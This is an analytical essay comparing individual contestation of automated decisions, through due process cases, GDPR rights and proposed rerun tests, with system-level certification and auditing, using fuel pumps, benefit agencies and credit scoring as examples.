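# Individual Contestation and System Certification as Ways of Holding AI Decisions to Account

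## Checking a decision and checking a system

When a machine measures a driver's speed, works out a benefit payment or scores a loan application, the result can be wrong, and there are two main ways to find out. The person affected can look at the evidence in the case and dispute it, or an independent body can examine the machine, or the whole system around it, and state whether it meets a set of requirements. Many countries use both. A driver can fight a speeding ticket in court, and the camera behind the ticket has usually passed official tests. But using one can weaken the other. A court may treat the certificate as a reason not to look closely at the individual case, and an agency may treat a working appeals process as a reason not to test its system. A third approach, which comes from elections, requires every result to leave evidence that does not depend on the software.

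### What accountability requires

People who defend either check usually say that it makes the decision accountable, and that word needs defining. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior.

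Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite that does not meet this definition alone, because published information does not necessarily bring scrutiny by any particular forum. An agency that posts its source code online has been transparent, but nobody has yet held it to account. The definition requires only that consequences be possible, and they need not be punishments. Many ombudsmen get people redress even though they cannot formally sanction anyone. Audit offices can usually expose waste but not stop it, and they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

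A machine cannot owe anyone a justification, so the actor has to be a person or organisation behind it. Kun (2025) makes this adjustment in *Can AI be Accountable?*, where the forum questions a responsible party and the forum's judgement should lead to changes in the system. Kun's historical model is clause 61 of Magna Carta, which allowed four of twenty-five elected barons to bring a complaint to the king and claim immediate redress. The twenty-five could back the claim with force.

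An individual dispute and a certification can both satisfy the definition, but they involve different forums. In a benefit appeal, a tribunal questions the agency about one claim and can order it to pay. In a certification, an assessor questions the maker about a design and can withhold the certificate. The claimant is a party to the appeal but normally has no part in the certification.

### The terms, at a fuel pump

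A fuel pump is a useful example because almost everyone has relied on one but hardly anyone has checked one. Metrology is the science of measurement, and legal metrology is the part of it that the law regulates. The field's intergovernmental body, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), sets out most of its terms in the *International vocabulary of terms in legal metrology* (2022).

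Type approval is a decision that a model of instrument complies with the legal requirements, after an evaluation of one or more specimens. Most US states require a type evaluation before anyone can sell a new model of fuel dispenser, according to *Everything you want to know about Commercial Retail Motor Fuel Dispensers* (2026) from NIST, the US government's standards institute. In verification, an official examines an individual device, such as one pump at a filling station, and marks it if it passes. NIST's *How Do You Measure Fuel at the Gas Pump?* (2026) describes the test, which US officials typically carry out at least once a year. They pump five gallons into a certified vessel, called a prover, and compare the amount in it with the pump's display.

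The volume in the prover is the reference value. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines a reference value as one that serves as a basis for comparison, and it defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus the reference value. Without a reference value, a reading may look odd, but nobody can show that it is wrong. The law allows some error, and NIST gives the tolerance for a pump in use as one cubic inch plus one more for each gallon. On a five-gallon test, that is six cubic inches either way, or about half a percent of the 1,155 cubic inches in five gallons. The tolerance for a new pump is half as large.

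For a benefit claim, the reference value would be the amount a careful official would award with complete records and a correct reading of the law. Someone has to work that out for each claim, which costs much more than filling a prover.

Conformity assessment is any demonstration that something meets specified requirements. The maker can do it, and the maker's own statement is called a declaration. Certification is a statement by a third party, such as a testing firm that certifies an agency's payment software against its published specification. The EU AI Act of 2024 provides for both routes. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and that in certain cases an independent organisation, called a notified body, carries it out.

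An audit is the gathering and evaluation of evidence against stated criteria, whether or not a certificate follows. For example, a benefits agency's reviewers might pull 500 files and recalculate each payment. Verma and colleagues' definition requires an audit to be independent. OIML requires only that the evaluation be objective, so its definition can cover an agency that audits itself.

The case file is the stored record of one decision and contains the inputs, the output, the version of the system and any intermediate data. For a benefit claim, it would include the earnings figures the system used, while for a tank of fuel it is little more than a receipt. Some devices compute their result from many sensor readings, which the case file does not always include.

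To contest a decision is to dispute it to try to have it changed, and case-level contestability also includes access to the evidence behind the decision. The European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain solely automated decisions, but what the right involves is less settled. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. They found no consensus on the nature of contestability, but they did find agreement that its purpose was to protect individuals. They also distinguish contestability from recourse in the narrow sense, which means assuming the decision is correct and telling people what they could change about themselves to get a different one. For example, a refused borrower who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan has recourse,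 while one who can show that the lender recorded the wrong income has grounds to contest the refusal.

Drivers can complain about a fuel pump too. In California, Santa Clara County's *Shopper FAQs* says inspectors will check the pump and take it out of service if it is out of tolerance and overcharging. But the inspector can't check the driver's purchase, because the fuel has already mixed with what was in the tank and can't be measured again. A driver could be right about having been overcharged and have no way to prove it. In a benefit claim, by contrast, the records survive, so a tribunal can redo the disputed decision.

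In certification, OIML's vocabulary uses "appeal" only for a request from the person or organisation that provides the item under assessment, or that is itself under assessment. The pump's manufacturer can therefore appeal against a refusal, but the driver can only lodge a complaint, meaning an expression of dissatisfaction with the assessor's activities.

### Four kinds of error

A wrong decision arrives as a letter with a number in it, whatever caused the error. But the cause largely determines who can find the error.

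Suppose the agency's system takes in a stranger's earnings because two people share a name. In this one case, the software calculates correctly from a wrong input. Testers will not notice the error because they use inputs they know to be right. The claimant knows what she earned and will spot the mistake at once if she can see the figure in her case file. Individual contestation is strongest against errors like this. Auditors can also find the error if they happen to draw the file and compare the earnings with an outside source, but repeating the calculation from the stored input would only reproduce it.

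Random error within permitted limits is close to the opposite case. JCGM defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. A pump in use may be off by eleven cubic inches, or about six fluid ounces, on a ten-gallon purchase. No driver will notice that, and a complaint about it would fail because the error is within the tolerance. The practical way to measure the scatter is to test repeatedly against a reference value, and a regulator then decides how much scatter to accept. Scatter matters to an individual mainly when a result falls just past a threshold. Metrologists therefore distinguish the risk of a wrong verdict on one result (specific risk) from the average risk over all results (global risk).

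Testing and auditing are better than individual contests at finding a fault shared by many cases, such as a worn meter that shortchanges every customer or a software update that drops the housing supplement for everyone who moved in the middle of a month. Each person affected sees one case and may blame bad luck or their own misunderstanding, but comparing many results with reference values reveals the pattern. In California, Sonoma County's *Weights and Measures Frequently Asked Questions* reports that inspectors fail about 5 percent of the fuel meters they inspect. Type approval protects less well against shared faults than periodic verification, because a laboratory test of a specimen doesn't reveal later wear or faults that appear under conditions the testers did not think of. A single contest can also expose a shared fault, but only if somebody asks whether other people's cases contain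 it.

The remaining kind of error is a wrong rule correctly applied. Fuel expands as it warms, so a warm gallon holds less energy than a cool one, as NIST notes. If the law entitled drivers to a quantity of energy, they could get less than they were owed even if every pump passed its volume test. A benefits agency makes the same kind of error if its system counts student grants as income when the statute exempts them. Certification will miss the error if it is in the specification, because the assessor checks whether the system meets the stated requirements. A caseworker who only rechecks the figures will also miss it. Finding it requires a forum that can judge the rule itself, usually a court, or an audit that checks the system against the statute. The scope of a right to contest therefore matters. The Australian proposal that Lyons and colleagues studied would let people challenge the "use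 or output" of an algorithm, which is broader than a right to correct one's own data.

### A benefits agency with 100,000 claims

In a hypothetical agency, an automated system decides 100,000 claims a year and makes errors that harm the claimant in 2 percent of them, wronging 2,000 people. If 5 percent of those people appeal and all succeed, appeals correct 100 decisions and leave the other 1,900 wrong.

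If auditors draw 500 of the 100,000 cases at random and decide each one again, they should expect to find 10 errors. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3, so 6 or 14 would not be surprising. If they find exactly 10, they can put the error rate between roughly 1.1 and 3.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. Reviewing 500 files is therefore enough to show the agency that it has probably wronged between 1,100 and 3,600 people, but it identifies only 10 of them. The auditors would have to review 5,000 files to expect to find 100 errors, the number that the appeals corrected.

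Appeals are a poor way to measure a system's error rate, which an audit measures well. A manager who counted only successful appeals would find 100 errors in 100,000 decisions and report an error rate of 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the true figure. A much better agency that made 200 errors and heard from half of the people affected would report the same rate.

Whether the audit or the appeals can help find the remaining errors depends on what caused the 2,000, which the example leaves open. If they all come from one software fault, 10 audited cases that share an odd feature may be enough for the agency to search its records and find the other 1,990. The 100 appeals would work just as well if someone compared them. If the 2,000 are separate wrong inputs, neither the audit nor the appeals would help the agency find the people whose cases are still uncorrected. The audit works only if the reviewers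 can establish the right answer in each file.

Public administrators have long known about both halves of this problem. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, issued a recommendation on quality assurance for benefit claims in 1973. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* describes the purpose of such systems as detecting and remedying both problems in individual cases and systemic problems.

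### Why look to measurement and elections

When should accountability depend mainly on the individual's power to inspect and dispute a decision, when is a test of the whole system enough, and when is neither enough without evidence independent of the software?

Metrology has worked on this for more than a century, because trade depends on measurements that the buyer cannot repeat. By NIST's count, there were at least eight definitions of the gallon before NIST was created in 1901, so a seller's gallon could meet one definition but not another. The National Conference on Weights and Measures (NCWM) has developed American standards since 1905, according to its *Retail Motor-Fuel Dispenser Manual*. Metrologists have had to decide how much error to permit and how often to test. They have also had to defend their instruments in individual disputes, and OIML counts demonstrating an instrument's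 condition in court as part of legal metrological control.

Elections are a harder case because the secret ballot deliberately removes the link between voter and vote, so a voter has no record of her own to show that the machine misread her ballot. The losing side has strong reason to doubt the count, and a certificate for the machine is unlikely to satisfy it. Election officials have long answered such doubts by recounting paper ballots in front of observers, and more recently some have added risk-limiting audits, which check a random sample of the ballots.

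## The case for letting people inspect the evidence in their own case

Supporters of case-level contestability start from the old legal idea that someone who stands to lose from an official decision should see the evidence and be able to answer it before the decision becomes final. In the United States, this falls under due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before taking away something a person is entitled to.

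### Due process, from caseworkers to software

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading case on benefits, New York City residents challenged how the city ended welfare payments, a process that involved no computers. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's continued eligibility recommended stopping the aid, and if a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, but could submit only a written statement. A full hearing was available after the payments had stopped.

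The Court held that this was not enough, because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on and so needed a hearing before the payments ended. At the hearing, they had to be able to speak to the official who would decide and question the witnesses against them. The official had to be impartial, give reasons for the decision and identify the evidence behind it. Drawing on an earlier decision of its own, the Court said that the government must show people the evidence against them and give them a chance to prove it false. It did not require a full trial or a free lawyer.

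The case of one plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, shows why people need to be able to challenge the facts used against them. Officials stopped his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. They restored the money the day after he filed his complaint, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had settled whether he used drugs. An auditor could have confirmed that the caseworker followed every step of the procedure without settling that question either. DeJesus was in the best position to challenge the claim because it was about him.

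Justice Black dissented, partly over cost. More than nine million Americans received public assistance, and the government would now have to keep paying people it believed ineligible until each had a hearing, with little hope of getting the money back. The majority accepted that hearings would cost more but thought the stakes for recipients outweighed the expense. Cost counted for more six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where the Court weighed the value of extra procedure against its expense and allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a hearing. Most American government decisions therefore come with less protection than *Goldberg* required for welfare.

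Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) applied the same reasoning to software. The automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step. Without one, an agency cannot give the notice that *Goldberg* requires, because its own staff may not know why the system cut someone off. Automation bias also weakens hearings, because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. Colorado's system wrongly applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast cancer. If a patient appealed, an officer who trusted the computer might just confirm that she was over the limit. Citron would require agencies to keep audit trails and train hearing officers about automation bias. Officers would also have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

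Citron also argues that the *Mathews* test leads courts to miscount the costs and benefits of examining software. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to find a fault in a benefits system, and one family stands to lose $3,000 because of that fault. A court that looks only at that family will refuse the expense. But if 1,000 families each stand to lose the same amount, finding the fault is worth $3 million.

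Few people who hold this position want to do without system tests. Citron would require agencies to run their software on test cases before launch and after every policy change. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) ask for regulators to test credit and other private scoring systems, and for individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores.

### Dignity, justification and harm

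Even if testing finds shared faults better than individual disputes do, there is a case for keeping both. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) separates three concerns behind calls to regulate algorithms. The instrumental concern is to prevent harms such as error and bias. The dignitary concern is to respect people's dignity and autonomy, and the justificatory concern is whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address dignity and justification, and proposes combining those rights with regulation of whole systems.

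Certification can do a lot about the instrumental concern but very little about dignity. If a certified system correctly refuses a woman's claim but nobody tells her why or lets her reply, better testing would not change the outcome. She can still object that officials decided something important about her life without having to answer to her.

Justification is less clear-cut. An assessor can confirm that a system uses only lawful factors, which answers part of the concern, but cannot say whether those factors justify the decision in a case the designers did not foresee. Someone has to hear the claimant to find that out. But if her complaint is that nobody should lose a benefit because of their postcode, she is objecting to a rule that applies to everyone, and a legislature or a court reviewing the whole scheme may be a better forum than her own appeal.

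Much of the disagreement over individual rights is about how much weight to give dignity. Someone who cares only about the number of wrong decisions will treat access to the case file as one of several ways to find errors and compare their costs, but someone who thinks a person is owed an answer will want access even where appeals correct few errors.

### What an effective contest needs

A right to contest a decision can be useless in practice. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways it can fail. The person may not know why the decision went against her, or may have an explanation she cannot check. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face a reviewer who has no standards to apply. She may also win and find that nothing changes. Preventing all five failures requires roughly six things.

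A person can contest a decision only if she has been told that it was made, that software played a part in it, and what the grounds were. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, say this notice should be detailed enough for her or her adviser to work out what to present in reply. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, describes a US policy that fell well short of this. In March 2025 the State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked in the first month and a half. The students received no evidence, and later notices mentioned only a criminal-records check, so a student whose post the software had misread would not have known what to dispute.

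The next kind of evidence is the inputs, which are the facts about her in the case file. If the agency has recorded a stranger's earnings as hers, seeing the figure may be all she needs to contest the decision.

The result can also be wrong when the inputs are right, so she needs to know the rule the system applied, in the version that decided her case. Citron's audit trail would record the rule behind each small step. The software's rule may also be narrower than the law. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a summary of Landau and colleagues' recommendations, gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". The software may look at a fixed list of factors, but the applicant should be able to prove necessity with other factors. The summary also says that contractors should not be able to block a challenge by calling the system a trade secret.

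Reading the rule may not help a person contesting a decision when the rule is a statistical model with hundreds of inputs. She then needs a way to change one input and see whether the result changes. Landau and colleagues say this requires the system to give the same output for the same inputs when she brings her challenge, so the agency has to keep old versions of the system and thorough records.

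A person contesting a decision also needs a reviewer who can change the result, because one who can only rerun the same software will get the same answer. *Goldberg* required a reviewer who had no part in the original decision.

The last requirement is a deadline, because a correct decision that arrives six months late does little for someone who can't pay the rent. New York's rules at the time of *Goldberg* called for a full hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but counsel conceded at oral argument that officials did not meet those limits.

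### Rerunning a loan decision

Most existing rights do not extend to testing. Stewart proposes adding this step through what he calls evidentiary rights. A person would have 30 days from an adverse decision to ask for access. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her own application to the version of the model used to decide her case. The lender or agency would have to return the score and percentile for each one, but would not have to reveal the model's formula.

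Take a hypothetical lender that approves applicants at or above the 60th percentile of its credit score. It refuses a woman at the 52nd percentile and gives "high debt-to-income ratio" as the reason. She earns $24 an hour for a 40-hour week, or $4,160 a month. Her file shows $1,750 a month in debt payments, a ratio of 42 percent, but that includes $350 for a car loan she has already paid off. Without it, the ratio would be 34 percent. She asks for access and gets these results:

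| What she changes | Percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52nd | Refused |
| Removes the car loan | 63rd | Approved |
| Keeps the loan, enters her pay as $49,920 a year | 58th | Refused |
| Keeps the loan, spells her name differently | 53rd | Refused |

The first run confirms that the lender has kept the right version. The second shows that the error caused the refusal, so once she proves that she paid off the car, the lender can't argue that it would have refused her anyway. Under Stewart's scheme, any change that turns a refusal into an approval is a ground for appeal.

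The third run is more debatable. It leaves her below the threshold, but Stewart would also allow an appeal when an applicant within 10 percentile points of the threshold moves by more than 5, and she moved by 6. The lender might answer that hourly workers pose a different risk. Stewart anticipates that argument and would make the lender justify the difference. The one-point change from the new spelling gives her no grounds for appeal.

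A change that flips the result is evidence of a mistake only if it corrects a false fact or alters something that should not matter. If she added $1,000 a month that she doesn't earn, the system would probably approve her, and rightly, but that wouldn't show that the original decision was wrong. People will disagree about what should not matter, and Stewart leaves that question to regulators and whoever hears the appeal.

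The numerical thresholds look too generous. Stewart estimates, from informal testing, that harmless rewording moves a score by 2 to 5 percentile points. The proposed threshold is 5 points for borderline applicants, which is the top of that range, and 15 points for others. By Stewart's figures, even a 20-point threshold would flag about 8 percent of altered inputs. If changes were independent, an applicant would have a 57 percent chance of at least one flag after 10 changes (1 − 0.92¹⁰) and a 98 percent chance after all 50. Changes to one application are not independent, so the true chances are probably lower, but many correctly refused applicants could still find grounds for appeal.

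A lender could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests. An applicant could not detect this cheating from her own results, so the reliability of her evidence would depend on how well somebody else checked the system.

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it in 1 of 11. This gap is weak evidence of what access would do for people who now lack it. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and Stewart says that selection effects almost certainly explain the association. One researcher coded every case, and in borderline cases counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could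 make specific, testable claims, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, which Stewart attributes to the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

### Houston's teachers and Eric Loomis

Two American rulings show more directly what courts make of a score that nobody outside the company can recompute.

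*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned software from the company SAS that the district used to rate teachers by estimating each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its formulas and code secret from the teachers and the district, so the teachers could see their scores but not recompute them. A federal court in Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right, and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The court said SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. The parties settled before trial, so the court never finally decided whether the district had violated the teachers' rights.

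Mistakes were also hard to correct in Houston. The district had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores. Even a teacher who had the full formula and proof of an error could not have had her score corrected on its own.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's due process claim. A judge had referred to a risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its developer would not reveal how the program weighed the factors. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It did require that judges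 receive written warnings about the score's limits, and said the score must not determine the sentence.

Loomis could check his inputs, but he could not see or test the rule. The Wisconsin court accepted this, while the Texas court wanted the teachers to be able to check the calculation. In 2019 the constitutional court of the German state of Saarland took a view closer to the Texas court's, in a dispute over a speed camera that did not store its raw measurement data. The facts of the two American cases also differed, since a score could largely decide a Houston teacher's future, whereas the Wisconsin judge had other evidence. But that difference matters only if the judge really weighs the other evidence, and Citron's concern about automation bias is a reason to doubt this. A written warning seems a weak safeguard when the judge does not have to explain how much the score counted.

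### What European law gives people in late 2026

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for these automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

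The word "solely" let a credit agency argue that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision, even though the bank knew little about how the agency had calculated the score. The EU Court of Justice largely closed this gap in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a refused borrower their score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A borrower can therefore use these rights against the agency, which has the information.

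In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court said that the credit agency had to give the customer an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so that they could contest the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how much different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

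This comes close to Stewart's testing step, except that the company can choose which variations to describe. The woman with the car loan might learn that a higher income would have got her approved, but not about the $350 error. A copy of her data under Article 15 should reveal that error.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses, because it applies even if a human made the final decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and access to public benefits. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a reviewer or a right to have the decision changed. The EU is phasing in the high-risk rules. It amended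 the Act in 2026, with changes in force from 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*.

The GDPR may change too. The European Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban in Article 22 and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included the change to Article 22. Another campaign group, Liberties, warns that a separate change, to Article 12, would make it harder for people to access their data. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected the European Parliament to agree its position in February,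 with negotiations to follow. The existing articles apply until those negotiations finish.

### Explanations, experts and dependence

Pamuk doubts that explanations give people as much power as their supporters promise. One popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes what would have to change for the system to decide in someone's favour. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as moving home or entering mental health treatment. The parents could hardly refuse, and they would have no way to question whether the advice made sense. They would know how to keep their child, but the state would gain more control over their lives.

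Fuller disclosure creates a different kind of dependence, because most people can't interpret a technical account of a model without experts, who often come from the companies that build these systems. The explanation may also be wrong. Developers often explain a complex model by training a simpler one to imitate it, and the explanation then describes the simpler model. If it gives low income as the reason when the real model relied mainly on postcode, a refused borrower will gather payslips that do little to challenge the decision.

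A good reply to the problem of unfaithful explanations is to rely on them less. Rerunning the actual model shows what it does, provided the test version matches the live one. An agency can also choose a model that people can read directly. Duke law professor Brandon Garrett holds that government cannot respect due process while relying on black-box AI, and that it should use "interpretable" systems, whose stated factors and weights are the ones that produce the prediction (Duke Law School, 2026). Landau and colleagues similarly say that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability and that, depending on the context, agencies should not use them.

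The reply on experts is only partly convincing. The woman with the paid-off car loan needs a copy of her file and a bank statement, not an expert. In harder cases people may need an expert, but it matters whether that expert works for them or for the vendor. *Goldberg* similarly let welfare recipients bring their own lawyer. Someone has to pay for the expert, though. Stewart suggests publicly funded testing services and standard sets of tests that run on request, but concedes that many people would still need professional help. Pamuk accepts that transparency can make decisions easier to contest, especially compared with total secrecy.

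Pamuk's larger objection is that people disputing their own results usually have to take the system's purpose for granted. They can show that a lender misread their debts, or that a child protection agency scored their family wrongly. But someone decided before their case began whether the agency should predict risk in families at all, and which families would bear the burden. Pamuk wants officials to justify those choices publicly, in terms that citizens can understand and reject.

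## The case for certifying the whole system

Supporters of system-level certification argue that testing finds errors more accurately than individual disputes do, and that it also covers people and harms those disputes miss. A tester starts from a correct answer and checks whether the system reaches it, whereas someone disputing a decision usually has to work backwards from whatever the system recorded.

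### Testing against a known answer

A thermocouple, which infers temperature from a voltage, shows why a later reconstruction can fail. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, explain that laboratories calibrate the device against known temperatures, but high heat can make its readings drift by an unknown amount. If a manufacturer later suspects that a furnace ran too cool, the stored readings can't show whether it did, because the drift affected them too. Britain's National Physical Laboratory solved this by putting a small piece of metal inside the thermocouple. The metal melts at a known temperature, which the device can use to correct its readings.

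Anyone who reconstructs a measurement from the device's own data has the same problem. If the sensor was wrong, the result can match the data and both can still be wrong. Germany's national metrology institute makes a similar argument about speed cameras. A tester with a reference value can detect the error. Adel and colleagues also consider a measurement incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty, which a single case file usually can't supply.

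This argument is strongest for physical instruments. When a system decides benefit claims, a test of the system can still miss a wrong input in a claimant's file. The test also shows only how the system behaved on the day it was tested, so supporters of certification have to assume that little has changed since.

Testing a system before launch can protect people who would never complain. In the hypothetical agency with 100,000 claims, 1,900 people still had wrong decisions after appeals. If testing had led the agency to fix a fault behind those errors before launch, the people it affected would not have needed to notice an error, understand it or appeal.

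Testing can also reveal disparities between groups. Suppose reviewers decide 2,000 claims again, half from native speakers of the country's main language and half from other people, and find 20 wrong refusals in the first group and 50 in the second. Each of the 70 refusals may look like an ordinary mistake. But the gap of 3 percentage points is more than three and a half times its standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

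The European Commission's *AI Act* page notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or benefits hard to assess. Comparing error rates across groups avoids part of this difficulty, because reviewers can find a disparity before anyone can explain it. But they need to know who belongs to which group, and data on ethnicity or health has special legal protection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets organisations that build or use AI process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they delete it afterwards. This permission is new for organisations that only use a system, and it does not oblige them to look for bias.

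### Harms with no complainant

Some harms leave no one with a decision to dispute. If a recruitment system hides a job advert from older users, they may never learn that the job existed. The clearest example is a general-purpose AI model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. There is no victim before an attack, and afterwards the victims have no case file to inspect because the model never made a decision about them. Finding the danger before an attack requires testing the model.

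The AI Act has separate rules for these models. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company following the code must decide who on its staff oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. Regulators can also act without a complaint from someone harmed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

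The absence of a complainant is a good reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but such a test is much weaker evidence than a test of a fuel pump, because nobody has a reference value for what a model can do. If testers fail to get an attack plan out of it, the model may be unable to produce one, or the testers may have asked badly. The Act also doesn't require these models to have a certificate from an outside body.

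### Mashaw on quality control

The classic academic version of this position predates the AI systems at issue. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that the hearings required by *Goldberg v. Kelly* could not make mass welfare decisions accurate, fair and prompt. Most claimants do not appeal, and many lack the knowledge or help to do it well. The agency may learn nothing even from a successful appeal, because the official who made the mistake may never hear about it.

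Mashaw's alternative was to treat good management as part of due process. An agency would sample its decisions, measure how often they were wrong or late, trace the causes, and correct its staff or its rules. Courts could then ask whether the agency had adequate quality control, as well as whether it had offered a hearing. This would protect claimants who never appealed and catch overpayments, which recipients rarely appeal.

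The main reply is that an agency's quality control tends to enforce whatever the agency or its funders care about. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main US cash welfare programme, was an early example. Reviewers checked samples of cases, and states could lose federal money if they overpaid too often, but wrongful refusals did not count towards the penalty. Brodkin and Lipsky (1983), in *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy*, argued that this encouraged welfare offices to demand more paperwork and made it harder for eligible people to get help.

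In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration selected disability benefits judges for extra review if they ruled for claimants unusually often. The judges' association sued, and in 1984 a federal court criticised the focus on how often judges granted benefits as unfair pressure on them. The court did not order the agency to stop, partly because the agency had already changed the programme. A review that targets only generous judges can raise measured consistency while making wrongful refusals more common.

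The best evidence on whether internal review reduces errors comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 percent of its judges' draft decisions for review by staff lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus, 2019) compares reviewed and unreviewed decisions using records of almost 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court reversed the Board.

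Random selection makes this stronger evidence than a simple comparison of reversal rates, because the two sets of cases should have been alike at the start. The study's explanation is that the Board also used the reviews to calculate its official accuracy rate. A stricter reviewer would have caught more errors but made the Board look worse.

*A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) gives a more hopeful account from Social Security. It describes how the agency's Appeals Council began recording its reasons for sending cases back and used the data to train judges and give them feedback, which is close to what Mashaw wanted. But Ray helped run the work, and the agency did not assign feedback at random, so the account is weaker evidence than the veterans study.

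Mashaw still seems right that appeals alone can't control quality. The record suggests that internal review needs to count wrongful refusals as well as overpayments, and that the people who find errors should not report to managers who are rated better when fewer errors are found.

### Huq on the well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, another American legal scholar, takes the argument further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq considers several possible grounds for demanding a human decision-maker instead of an automated one, including accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and being given reasons, and the need for individual treatment. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. Human officials are also inaccurate and biased, and often can't give a true account of their own reasoning. Huq would usually give people an enforceable right to "a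 well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predicted frequencies match the actual ones. Among claims that a system scores as 10 percent likely to be fraudulent, investigators should find fraud in about 10 of every 100. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, where S is the score and Y = 1 means that the claim is fraudulent. Huq uses the term more broadly, to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination too.

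Calibration alone gives an individual very little. Imagine 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. A system that scores every claim at 5 percent is calibrated but useless. Suppose half the claims come from each of two districts, with 400 fraudulent claims in the first and 100 in the second. A system that looks only at the district will give scores of 8 percent and 2 percent, and it will also be calibrated. But it treats an honest person in the first district as four times as suspect as an honest person in the second. The person in the first district can't refute her score by proving that she is honest, because the system never predicted that every claim from her district was fraudulent.

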